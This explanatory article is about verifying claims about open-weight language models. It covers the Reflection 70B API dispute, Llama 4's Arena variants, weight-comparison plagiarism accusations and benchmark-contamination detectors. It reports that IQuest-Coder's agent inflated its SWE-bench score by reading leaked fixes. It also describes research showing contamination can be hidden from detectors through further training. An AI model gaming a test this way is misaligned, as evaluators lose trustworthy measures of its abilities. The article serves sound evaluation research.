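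Settings can affect a model's scores more than compression does, even when everything works. In a later test of Qwen3.8 27B, Quesma, the company that published Migdał's test, reproduced Qwen's official scores and found little difference between the original and copies compressed to as low as four bits. Scores changed drastically with how long the model reasoned before answering, and the best scores needed around 8,000 tokens of reasoning. Someone who chooses a larger copy and cuts its reasoning short to save time could easily get worse answers than someone who lets a smaller copy finish.

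## Exposing false claims about a model

Faulty settings and conversions can also make an honest developer's claims look false. The people who examined Reflection 70B in September 2024 had to allow for this possibility while its developers were still uploading new files.

### Reflection 70B: the downloadable files

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small New York startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on X on September 5. He described it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to look for and correct mistakes in its reasoning before answering. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". GPT-4o was one of OpenAI's best models at the time. The training data came from Glaive AI, a startup Shumer had invested in, and its founder, Sahil Chaudhary, had supplied the benchmark scores.

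Some researchers immediately distrusted the scores, according to Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter. Most early attention was favourable, however, and the model topped Hugging Face's trending list within a day.

The first damaging result came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that host them. It ran the released weights on the general-knowledge test MMLU and announced on September 7 that Reflection had scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, as VentureBeat (2024) reported. Shumer had claimed 89.9%. A fine-tune scoring worse than its supposed base model is strong evidence that something is wrong with the files, but it doesn't show what. Shumer replied that the upload to Hugging Face had damaged the weights and that the version on his company's API was better.

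Artificial Analysis also tried Reflection's special system prompt on several other models and found that it made no difference, according to Air Street Press. The test didn't require Reflection's weights or API. It is weak evidence against Reflection, because the prompt could still help a model trained to follow it.

The developers uploaded replacements, one of them with a model card, *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, that described it as the "new, working version". A tester, Kristoph, ran the latest version, hosted by the company Hyperbolic, on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The results are in gileneo's *Report* (2024), a discussion thread on Hugging Face. In seven subjects Reflection scored within about two percentage points of Llama 3.1 70B, and in mathematics it scored three points higher. These results weakened the original claim more than the first test had, because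 the model was evidently not broken, and a damaged upload could no longer explain why it wasn't far ahead of the model it was based on.

One useful check could be done without a graphics card. Two of the uploads had names suggesting they came from the second and third passes through the training data. Enigrand, who started a Hugging Face thread about them, compared the checksums that the site displays for each file and gave the example of the last of the 15 weight files, which was identical in both uploads. Another pass through the data would almost certainly have changed the weights, so at least that part of the "new" version was not new. It is unclear from the match whether somebody had mixed up the files or was stalling.

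To find out which Llama the model came from, testers had to compare weights. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same layout, so a tester can subtract each one's weights from the matching weights in the suspect model and see which leaves smaller differences. VentureBeat reported that a third party's comparison on GitHub pointed to Llama 3. Leafspark published quantized copies of the model as *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B-GGUF* and pinned a comparison with both Llamas on that page, covering the first ten of the model's 80 layers.

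This kind of comparison is strong evidence of which model a file came from, and here the MMLU score had also matched Llama 3's. The comparison is much weaker evidence of dishonesty, because Shumer said the first upload had mixed several models' weights, and checking ten layers couldn't rule that out. The most charitable explanation is that the developers had published the files without checking what was in them.

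### Reflection 70B: the private API

After Shumer's explanation, the dispute was about a model that outsiders couldn't download. He gave Artificial Analysis access to a private API, and on September 8 the company reported impressive performance, though below the announced level. It also said it couldn't verify which model it had tested and asked why that version's weights weren't public.

Other people sent requests through OpenRouter to a private API of Shumer's. They concluded that the API was passing the requests on to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and returning its answers. Replies to gileneo in another thread, titled *Report*, list the evidence, some of which is much stronger than the rest.

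Users asked the model questions that led it to identify itself as Claude. This proves little, because a model trained on text that Claude wrote may also identify itself that way. Users also noticed that the word "Claude" was missing from replies. One commenter argued that if OpenRouter had reached the wrong server by accident, nobody would have set up a filter to remove the word. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a filter caused the omission.

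The best evidence came from how the API split text into tokens. Each family of models splits text in its own way, and a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, the component that does the splitting. A user can limit a reply to a few tokens, see where the text breaks off, and compare that with how known models would split the same words. Reflection was supposed to be a fine-tuned Llama, so it should have split text as Llama does, but users reported that the API split it as Claude does.

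Air Street Press reports that as people worked this out, the model behind the API seemed to change to GPT-4o, then GPT-4o mini, then a Llama model, and OpenRouter withdrew access. By then, X user Shin Megami Boson had posted many screenshots and accused Shumer of fraud. None of these checks needed the weights, but nobody can repeat them now, so the case depends on screenshots and users' memories.

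Some people defended the model, and several X users posted good results. In gileneo's first thread, a user called nisten ran the weights at home, failed to reproduce any of the suspicious behaviour, and told critics from r/LocalLLaMA to run the model themselves before complaining. Others correctly replied that they would expect this result if the API was serving a different model, since the accusation was about the API and nisten had tested only the files. nisten also found that the model did better with a corrected chat template, so tests run without one may have understated its performance.

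On September 10 Shumer apologized, saying he had gotten ahead of himself. Chaudhary admitted the same day that he had not been able to reproduce the benchmark scores. He denied running any other company's model behind the API but did not dispute what users had seen, and said he was still trying to understand the different tokenizer and the missing word.

### The post-mortem

Chaudhary published his account in early October, along with weights, training data and evaluation code. According to VentureBeat (2024), he said a bug in how the code handled responses from an external API had inflated some of the scores.

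| Benchmark | Subject | Announced | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | advanced science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | programming | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said on X that he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of Hyperbolic who had worked on hosting the model, objected that at least four had changed. Chaudhary's count is defensible if small changes are ignored. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a two-point fall is about three answers, and the change in IFEval could also be chance. The falls in MATH and GSM8K are too large to be chance, and the bug was said to have mattered most on those two benchmarks.

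The revised MMLU score was still far above what Artificial Analysis had measured on the first upload, and it came from the developer's own run. Publishing the code and weights let others check the score, but Shumer himself said he was still trying to reproduce the results.

r/LocalLLaMA was unconvinced. Chaudhary's post-mortem said that some of the odd behaviour was reproducible with the released model, and again denied any use of Claude or any filtering of words. A member called FuckSides pointed out that he'd had a month in which to train a new model to claim that it was Claude. The October weights can't rule this out. If the developers had published a checksum of the model behind the API in September, outsiders could at least have confirmed that the October files were the same ones. Another member, DangerousBenefit, found many instances of "as an AI language model" in the training data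 and suspected that much of it came from ChatGPT. That may be true, but it has no bearing on what was answering requests in September.

Outsiders established that the first weights scored far below the announced results, and the developers conceded that some of those results were wrong. No one disputes that the first upload differed from the model on the API, since Shumer's own defence depended on that difference. The claim that the API was serving Claude is well supported, but Chaudhary denies it. Intent to deceive is even harder to prove, particularly on Shumer's part, because Chaudhary said Shumer had no access to the API's code or servers. Air Street Press states as fact that the API was serving Claude, but presents fraud as its own opinion.

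### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and advertised Maverick's high rating on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in his newsletter that the rating belonged to a different version "optimized for conversationality". VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* describes his complaint. Meta had acknowledged using an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could spot the substitution without testing the model.

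LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the Maverick version released on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd.

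Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* covers the interview, which LeCun gave as he left the company. He also said he was hardly involved with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand, but his account fits what was already public.

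### The best of 27 scores

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on a separate vision leaderboard. They found these by collecting battles from the site between January and March. They were academic and industry researchers, not hobbyists, and several worked at Cohere, whose open-weight models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study because they were dissatisfied with how often the Arena showed Cohere's model to voters.

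A company that tests many variants can release the one with the best score and withdraw the rest. As with the category winners on the UGI Leaderboard, that score probably reflects luck as well as quality. How much luck raises the score depends mainly on the number of votes. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes.

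Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model, all with a true rating of 1200, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of 27 normally distributed errors averages about 2.0 standard errors, so the best copy will score about 1220, although it is no better than the others. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the best copy's advantage falls to about 13 points.

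Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 1,200 votes for each variant leave a sampling error of 10 points, their measured ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4. The best of 27 will then score about 45 points above the average variant. True differences account for four fifths of the variance, so about 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. The company has then mostly found a variant that Arena voters prefer, though it may not be better at anything else.

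Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is normal for ratings with margins of error of about 20 points either way. The 38-point gap between the different versions would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so it probably reflects some real difference in performance.

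LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. They did, but Singh and colleagues' point was that a company that can see both scores can choose the higher one, even if the difference is noise. LMArena had a stronger objection to a simulation in their paper that seemed to show very large gains. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and that it mixes lucky scores with real differences in quality. The note also argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best model.

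The paper's summary box gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20. Those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points in the variants' measured ratings. Both are much larger than the error in a rating with over a thousand votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to be real rather than luck. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The rough formula gives 14, which is close enough to suggest that LMArena was right about the size of the effect.

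LMArena also replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit variants, and that it only published scores for publicly available models. Willison was disappointed with LMArena's first, shorter reply. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) argued that this first reply avoided the question of cherry-picking, and asked for a note beside each top model showing how many variants its maker had tried and how each variant scored.

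LMArena has since changed its rules in a different way. It promised that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, the site would label the released model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes help because nobody used them to choose the model. If a model had 3,000 votes before release and the site added 2,000 more to that total, the 13-point advantage would shrink to about 8 points.

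According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), by April 30, 2026, every model tested anonymously before release had a preliminary score until enough new votes came in. A company that shows a model openly on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that this version is identical to the one it releases, and the site removes the model if the two differ. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, and they receive the results privately.

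The new rule on identical versions addresses the larger fault in Meta's case. A lucky choice among 27 variants might raise a model's score by 20 points and its rank by a few places, but it could hardly explain a fall from second to 32nd.

### What users found in the released Llama 4

On r/LocalLLaMA, Dr_Karminski was "incredibly disappointed" and showed the new models doing worse than DeepSeek V3 on tasks such as simulating balls bouncing inside a heptagon. An independent user tested Maverick on Aider's polyglot benchmark of 225 programming tasks, and it scored 16%, or about 36 tasks. Meta had advertised a context window of 10 million tokens for Scout, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that early users on Reddit found its performance declined starting at 32,000 tokens.

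Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests how well models follow long, complicated plots. According to The Decoder, Maverick scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens and Scout 15.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. These results and the Reddit reports are good evidence that the long context windows were much less useful than advertised.

Many of the home users who complained had probably used a copy on somebody else's server, because both models are too large for a good consumer graphics card. Scout has 109 billion weights, and a typical 4-bit copy would take up nearly 70 gigabytes, almost three times the memory of such a card. Maverick has about 400 billion weights and would need around 250 gigabytes.

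Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed Llama 4's poor early results on hosting services, which he said needed several days to get their software working properly. He was at least partly right that early results were unreliable. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting answers in the form "The best answer is A", and when it started to accept them, Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Lambert, despite his anger about the Arena rating, thought the released Maverick was "quite smart". Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models that Epoch tracked at the time of release.

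A more serious accusation reached r/LocalLLaMA when someone reposted an anonymous message, supposedly from a Meta researcher, alleging that managers had suggested training on benchmark questions. Al-Dahle denied it, and forum members doubted that the message was authentic. The poor results on new tasks don't settle the matter, since a weak model can do poorly on them even if it never trained on benchmark questions.

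### Pangu and Solar Open

Comparing weights is most convincing when the model and its suspected parent have the same layout, as was the case with Llama 3. When the layouts differ, testers have to compare summaries of the weights, which makes it easier to mistake a common feature for a sign of copying.

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A "mixture of experts" (MoE) model uses only part of its network for each token. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025), lists six authors, although Zhang (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

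The method takes the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four matrices per layer that control how the model relates each token to others in the text. This gives four lists with one number per layer. It then rescales the lists to the same mean and spread, and correlates one model's lists with the other's. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations between 0.867 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

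Yoon and colleagues included sensible controls. Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B still had almost the same pattern as the original, and so did an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had openly converted into a mixture of experts. The method can therefore recognize a model derived from another, but it is less clear how often it would wrongly link unrelated models. It reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number, so two models whose numbers rise and fall with depth in a similar way will correlate strongly even if nobody copied anything. Correlations within the Qwen family also went as high as 0.9. And twelve models make 66 pairs, so the most similar pair would always stand out to some extent.

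Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged using other people's open-source code, which a developer can do without copying any weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder. The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that Huawei copied the model, and neither Huawei's denial nor the analysis's removal settles the question.

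A similar accusation collapsed within three days in January 2026. Ko Seokhyun, who runs the South Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Korean company Upstage's Solar Open 100B was a modified copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Solar Open was one of five entries in a government programme that required models to be trained from scratch, and one entry was about to be eliminated.

Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer, using cosine similarity:

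cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here a and b are the two lists of weights, and a result of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The result for one layer was 0.99. But LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two lists of them point in much the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one goes up where the other goes down. Subtracting the average from each list first gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 for these two lists.

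Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the accuser's own reanalysis, makes this correction and adds the comparisons that the original lacked.

| Pair of models | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | known fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
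| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's Phi was more similar to GLM than Solar Open was. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case someone had shifted the layers, and found no match. The company does not treat the low correlation as proof that Solar Open is original. The LayerNorm weights it compared make up about 190,000 of 100 billion parameters, and the known fine-tune's LayerNorm weights had changed only slightly, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of much longer retraining.

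On January 2, before the reanalysis, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, presented training logs and intermediate versions of the model to about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. Digital Today reports that he also compared the tokenizers. About 80,000 of Solar Open's 196,000 tokens, or 41%, were in GLM's vocabulary, while he put the usual overlap within a model family at more than 70%. The disputed weights were 0.0004% of the model, too small a sample to support his argument that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. The logs and intermediate versions were better evidence, because a model that started from GLM would have been able to write from the beginning of its training.

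Ko apologized on January 3. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he said he had published before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national discussion. Comparing either model with Phi, which was free to download, would have exposed the mistake before he made the accusation.

### IQuest-Coder and a leaky test

A score can also be false because the test gave the model a way to cheat. IQuestLab, a Chinese developer, first reported that its open-weight model IQuest-Coder-V1 solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified, then reran the test and lowered the figure to 76.2%. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the first run used outdated copies of the software projects that still contained changes programmers made after reporting each fault, so an agent could find the solution by reading those changes.

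Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the usual precaution, which is to delete everything in a project's history that is later than the report of the fault. The correction removed 26 of the model's successes on the benchmark's 500 tasks, which moved it from well above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% to slightly below it. Someone with only the weights could have rerun the benchmark properly and got a lower score, but they would have needed the original test environment or a record of the agent's commands to find out why.

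## Finding leaked test questions

IQuest-Coder's agent could find answers while it was taking the test. Test questions can also appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, and the model can then score well partly by recalling them.

### How the questions get in

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text collected from the web, so some leakage is hard to avoid. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that public training collections such as RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data overlapped with 8% to 18% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. They also found overlaps in text written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a developer who trains on another model's output can train on test questions by accident.

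Hobbyists mostly fine-tune existing models on ready-made datasets. In late 2023, two popular ones, UltraFeedback and Nectar, included prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Anyone who trained a model on either dataset also trained it on part of the test, often without knowing it. Merging models then spread the problem, because a merged model can inherit what the original models memorized even if its maker never trains anything.

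### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2023. Its staff had tried to compare several published models and found the developers' scores nearly impossible to reproduce, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Anyone could submit a model. The leaderboard ran the Evaluation Harness, free testing software from the research lab EleutherAI, on spare capacity in Hugging Face's computing cluster, according to the company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. Every model got the same questions in the same order, and the leaderboard ranked models by their average score across the tests. By late 2023 there were six tests: ARC (science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (everyday reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics).

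By December 2023, many of the top 20 models had only 7 billion weights. One user downloaded the model in seventh place and found that it couldn't follow basic instructions. In the thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, users listed ten of the top 20 that seemed to have been trained on the two datasets, either directly or through a parent model. They could do this without running any models, because Nectar labels the source of each entry and most uploaders had named their models' parents. Users removed two of the ten, one made by Upstage and the other derived from an Upstage model, when they noticed that Upstage had trained on a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback.

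SaylorTwift, a Hugging Face maintainer, ran a detection program on the models, reported contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and promised to flag them and hide flagged models by default. Some users protested that the suspect models were the best they had tried for role-play or humour. They may have been right, since contamination makes a score unreliable but doesn't necessarily make the model bad. Clémentine Fourrier, who led Hugging Face's evaluation work, replied that leaked mathematics questions hardly matter to somebody who wants dialogue for a fantasy game.

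Models' ancestry soon became hard to trace. kno10 opened a thread to report MistralTrix-v1, a hobbyist's model, and traced the model back to Nectar through five ancestors. One link doesn't match exactly, because the model's immediate parent was a merge that included quantum-v0.01, while the evidence concerned quantum-dpo-v0.1. CultriX, who had fine-tuned the model in about an hour and knew nothing of its ancestry, asked how anyone knew that the earlier models were contaminated. Fourrier couldn't find why they had originally been flagged, and suggested that someone had edited a post or that the maintainers had linked the wrong thread. A model's ancestry can show that it could have inherited the questions, but not how much of them it retains after several rounds of merging and training.

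Another suspect, Marcoroni-7B-v3, had scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was fine-tuned from. Its makers deleted it, but rishiraj complained in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* that others had already used it in many merges. mlabonne, who wrote popular guides to building models, was one of those affected. Embarrassed to have spread contaminated models, mlabonne wanted all of them flagged. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, then reported that every 7-billion-weight model with a higher average than mlabonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared contaminated. Other users had already alleged that NeuralBeagle14-7B was contaminated too.

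The maintainers checked reports by hand. When CoreyMorris asked for a list of contaminated models in *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, they replied that they kept one manually, because an automatic process would let people flag competitors' models. Retesting every model would have taken a lot of computing time, because the leaderboard hadn't saved the token probabilities that the detector needed. A developer called fblgit, one of whose models had been flagged, compared the exercise to a witch hunt and argued for replacing GSM8K instead. The argument was self-interested, but Hugging Face replaced GSM8K within months.

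### Searching the training data

According to the documentation of OpenCompass, a model-testing toolkit, the most direct way to find leaked test questions is to search the training data for them. Outsiders can usually do this only for published fine-tuning datasets.

A search for matching text also misses reworded questions. LMSYS (2023) trained a 13-billion-weight model on rephrased MMLU questions, and it scored 85.9 on the real test. Neither searches for shared strings of words nor a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) detected the leak. The embedding comparison didn't reliably distinguish a rephrased history question from other history questions.

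It can also be unclear what counts as a leak. MetaMath, a popular mathematics dataset, contains reworded questions from GSM8K. Its makers said they had used only GSM8K's training questions, which were published for that purpose. Fourrier answered that, according to LMSYS, some of GSM8K's test questions were already near-copies of its training questions. A developer could therefore follow the rules and still train on questions very close to those in the test.

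### Measuring how predictable the questions are

A model usually gives higher probabilities to text that it has trained on, so testers can look for benchmark questions with suspiciously high probabilities. One method, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text. For a 50-token question with K set to 20, it uses the ten least likely tokens. A memorized text should contain fewer very unlikely tokens than an unseen one, which normally has a few. The tester needs the probability of every token in the question, which usually requires access to the weights.

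Leaderboard users ran a related program that compares a suspect model with a reference model on each test question. It reports the share of questions with a result below 0.1. According to its instructions, a share above 0.85 is strong evidence that the suspect model was trained on the benchmark. In clefourrier's *Discussion thread*, the user Mihaiii reported 0.96 on GSM8K for a model trained on MetaMath, but also 0.80 for a model that nobody suspected. Another participant found that changing the reference model changed the results considerably.

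In *Tool*, Yeyito offered to run the program on other people's models. The original Mistral-7B scored 0.91, while two of its fine-tunes scored around 0.7 to 0.8, even though a fine-tune has been trained on everything its parent was. Different reference models may explain part of this gap, but the program was clearly measuring something besides exposure. Yeyito asked people not to use the scores to accuse anyone, and later stopped testing because of the computing cost.

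In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) tested the 0.85 rule on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. Going by the percentages they report, the rule detected only ten. Several other methods detected around two thirds or more, but only after the researchers had tuned them on questions they knew the models hadn't seen. Real investigators seldom have such questions.

A dispute in June 2024 shows how easily people could misread the score. In *FLAG*, fblgit (2024) compared two versions of Luxia, a model from the company Saltlux, got 0.29 on GSM8K, and announced a 29% increase in contamination. Fourrier agreed to flag the newer version when its makers didn't respond. They then explained that they had retrained the model to use fewer colons, because the leaderboard's software treated a colon as the end of an answer and cut off models that wrote "step by step:" before starting their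 working. They also repeated the test against the model's actual parent and got 0.34, still far below 0.85. Fourrier removed the flag and invited fblgit to check the explanation against the saved answers, which were public. Removing it was right, because there was no good evidence of a leak. But the test couldn't show that Luxia was clean either, since it had missed 51 of 61 contaminated models.

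### Comparing old questions with new ones

Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. This requires only the model's answers, so it works through an API too.

| Method | What the tester needs | Common reason for failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for matching text | Training data | The leaked questions have different wording |
| Measure how predictable the questions are | Token probabilities, often with a reference model or unseen questions | The model knows the style of the questions, not the questions themselves |
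| Compare old and new questions | The model's answers and a comparable set of new questions | The new questions differ in difficulty or format |

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K using 1,205 new problems by human writers, called GSM1k. The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new ones were probably no harder.

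Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a small open model trained for mathematics, got 82.6% of the 1,319 old problems right and 75.4% of the new ones. To see whether chance could explain the gap, pool the two sets, which gives an overall success rate of 79.2%. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.792 × 0.208 × (1/1319 + 1/1205)) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The 7.2-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance in a single comparison. With a different prompt it was 7.4 points.

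Even so, the model may never have seen the test questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, and this model's was relatively low for one with such a large gap. They suspect that information about correct solutions leaked through the separate model that graded its reasoning during training. A developer can also create a gap without intending to cheat, by training on many similar problems or by saving several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best benchmark score. The Llemma models, by contrast, showed almost no gap even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

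Some gaps between scores on the old and new problems depend on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct did 6.2 points worse on the new problems with the standard prompt, but only 2.3 points worse with another, a gap that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL did 3.1 points better on the new problems with the standard prompt and 6.4 points worse with the other. Changing the prompt also raised its score on the old problems from 18.7% to 76.0%, so its score with the standard prompt probably reflected mainly whether it used the expected answer format.

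Dekoninck and colleagues' method, ConStat, allows for differences in difficulty between the old and new questions. It runs about 20 reference models on both sets, fits a curve relating the two scores, and uses the curve to predict a suspect model's score on the old set from its score on the new one. In their example, a model that gets 60% on the new set should get 37% on the old one but gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. ConStat detected 98% of the deliberately contaminated models. In May 2024 it estimated that the top three 7-billion-weight models on the Open LLM Leaderboard had GSM8K scores about nine points too high.

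Dekoninck and colleagues count a score as contaminated if it doesn't carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause, so ConStat cannot show that anyone trained on the test. They point out that picking the best of thousands of models would also inflate the winners' scores, particularly when people choose merge settings by benchmark results. ConStat's result also depends on which new questions are used. Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared inflated by 36 points when compared with MathQA, but MathQA is multiple-choice and requires an immediate answer, while GSM8K lets a model write out its working.

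### How reliable the detectors are now

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made leaked questions harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than after the same training without those questions. Given one question the model had seen and one it hadn't, the best detector would rank the seen one as more suspicious 89% of the time.

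They then gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to other problems. This made the contamination harder to detect, but the model kept about five points of its advantage over an uncontaminated model with the same training. When they instead contaminated a finished reasoning model as the last step, most detectors did little better than guessing, because the model had also become more confident about similar unseen questions. A developer could use either method to cheat, and one who contaminated a model by accident might hide the evidence just by continuing with normal training.

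*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods for detecting leaked test questions on 25 models, mostly ones whose training data is known. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One of them, CoDeC, has the model predict a test question alone and then again after seeing another question from the same benchmark. The extra question usually improves the prediction, but it tends to help less, or even make the prediction worse, if the model has already trained on the benchmark. CoDeC could roughly separate familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, but it couldn't tell which half of a benchmark a model had seen.

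LLM Dataset Inference, another of the three, compares suspect questions with similar ones that the model certainly hasn't seen. OLMo 2's developers trained it on GSM8K's training questions, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method wrongly reported that the model had been trained on both, perhaps because those benchmarks' training questions differ in style from their test questions. Overall, the method was right in 12 of 18 cases and CoDeC in nine. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15.

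Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. But *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) also found that none of the methods tested, alone or combined, could reliably identify contaminated mathematics questions. For now, a detector's result can justify a closer look at a model, but published training data is much better evidence.

### Why Hugging Face replaced the tests, then closed the leaderboard

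Hugging Face introduced a second edition in June 2024, after evaluating about 7,400 models. It gave three reasons: models had reached ordinary human performance on several tests, some models showed signs of contamination, and some tests contained errors, including the colon rule that had affected Luxia. The harder replacement tests included MMLU-Pro, which offers ten possible answers instead of four, and GPQA, which has restricted access to its questions to reduce leaks.

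The company also changed the scoring so that random guessing scored zero. On a test with two possible answers, a model that got 52% right now scored 4 out of 100, because 52% is 4% of the way from chance (50%) to a perfect score. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Because the company introduced the new tests and the new scoring together, those moves can't show how much contamination there had been.

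The new edition's software rejected some correct mathematics answers because of their formatting, so Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

In March 2025 burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was retired and recommended Chatbot Arena and community leaderboards instead. By then the project had evaluated about 11,000 models over two years, according to Fourrier. Most of the second edition's questions were public, so they would have needed replacing too. This probably contributed to the decision, since Fourrier had earlier described adding new tests as "insanely costly".

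### Secret questions and checkable ones

The usual defence against contamination is to keep the questions private, as DontPlanToEnd does for the UGI Leaderboard. Several users wanted Hugging Face to do the same, but one objected that hidden tests are not "open".

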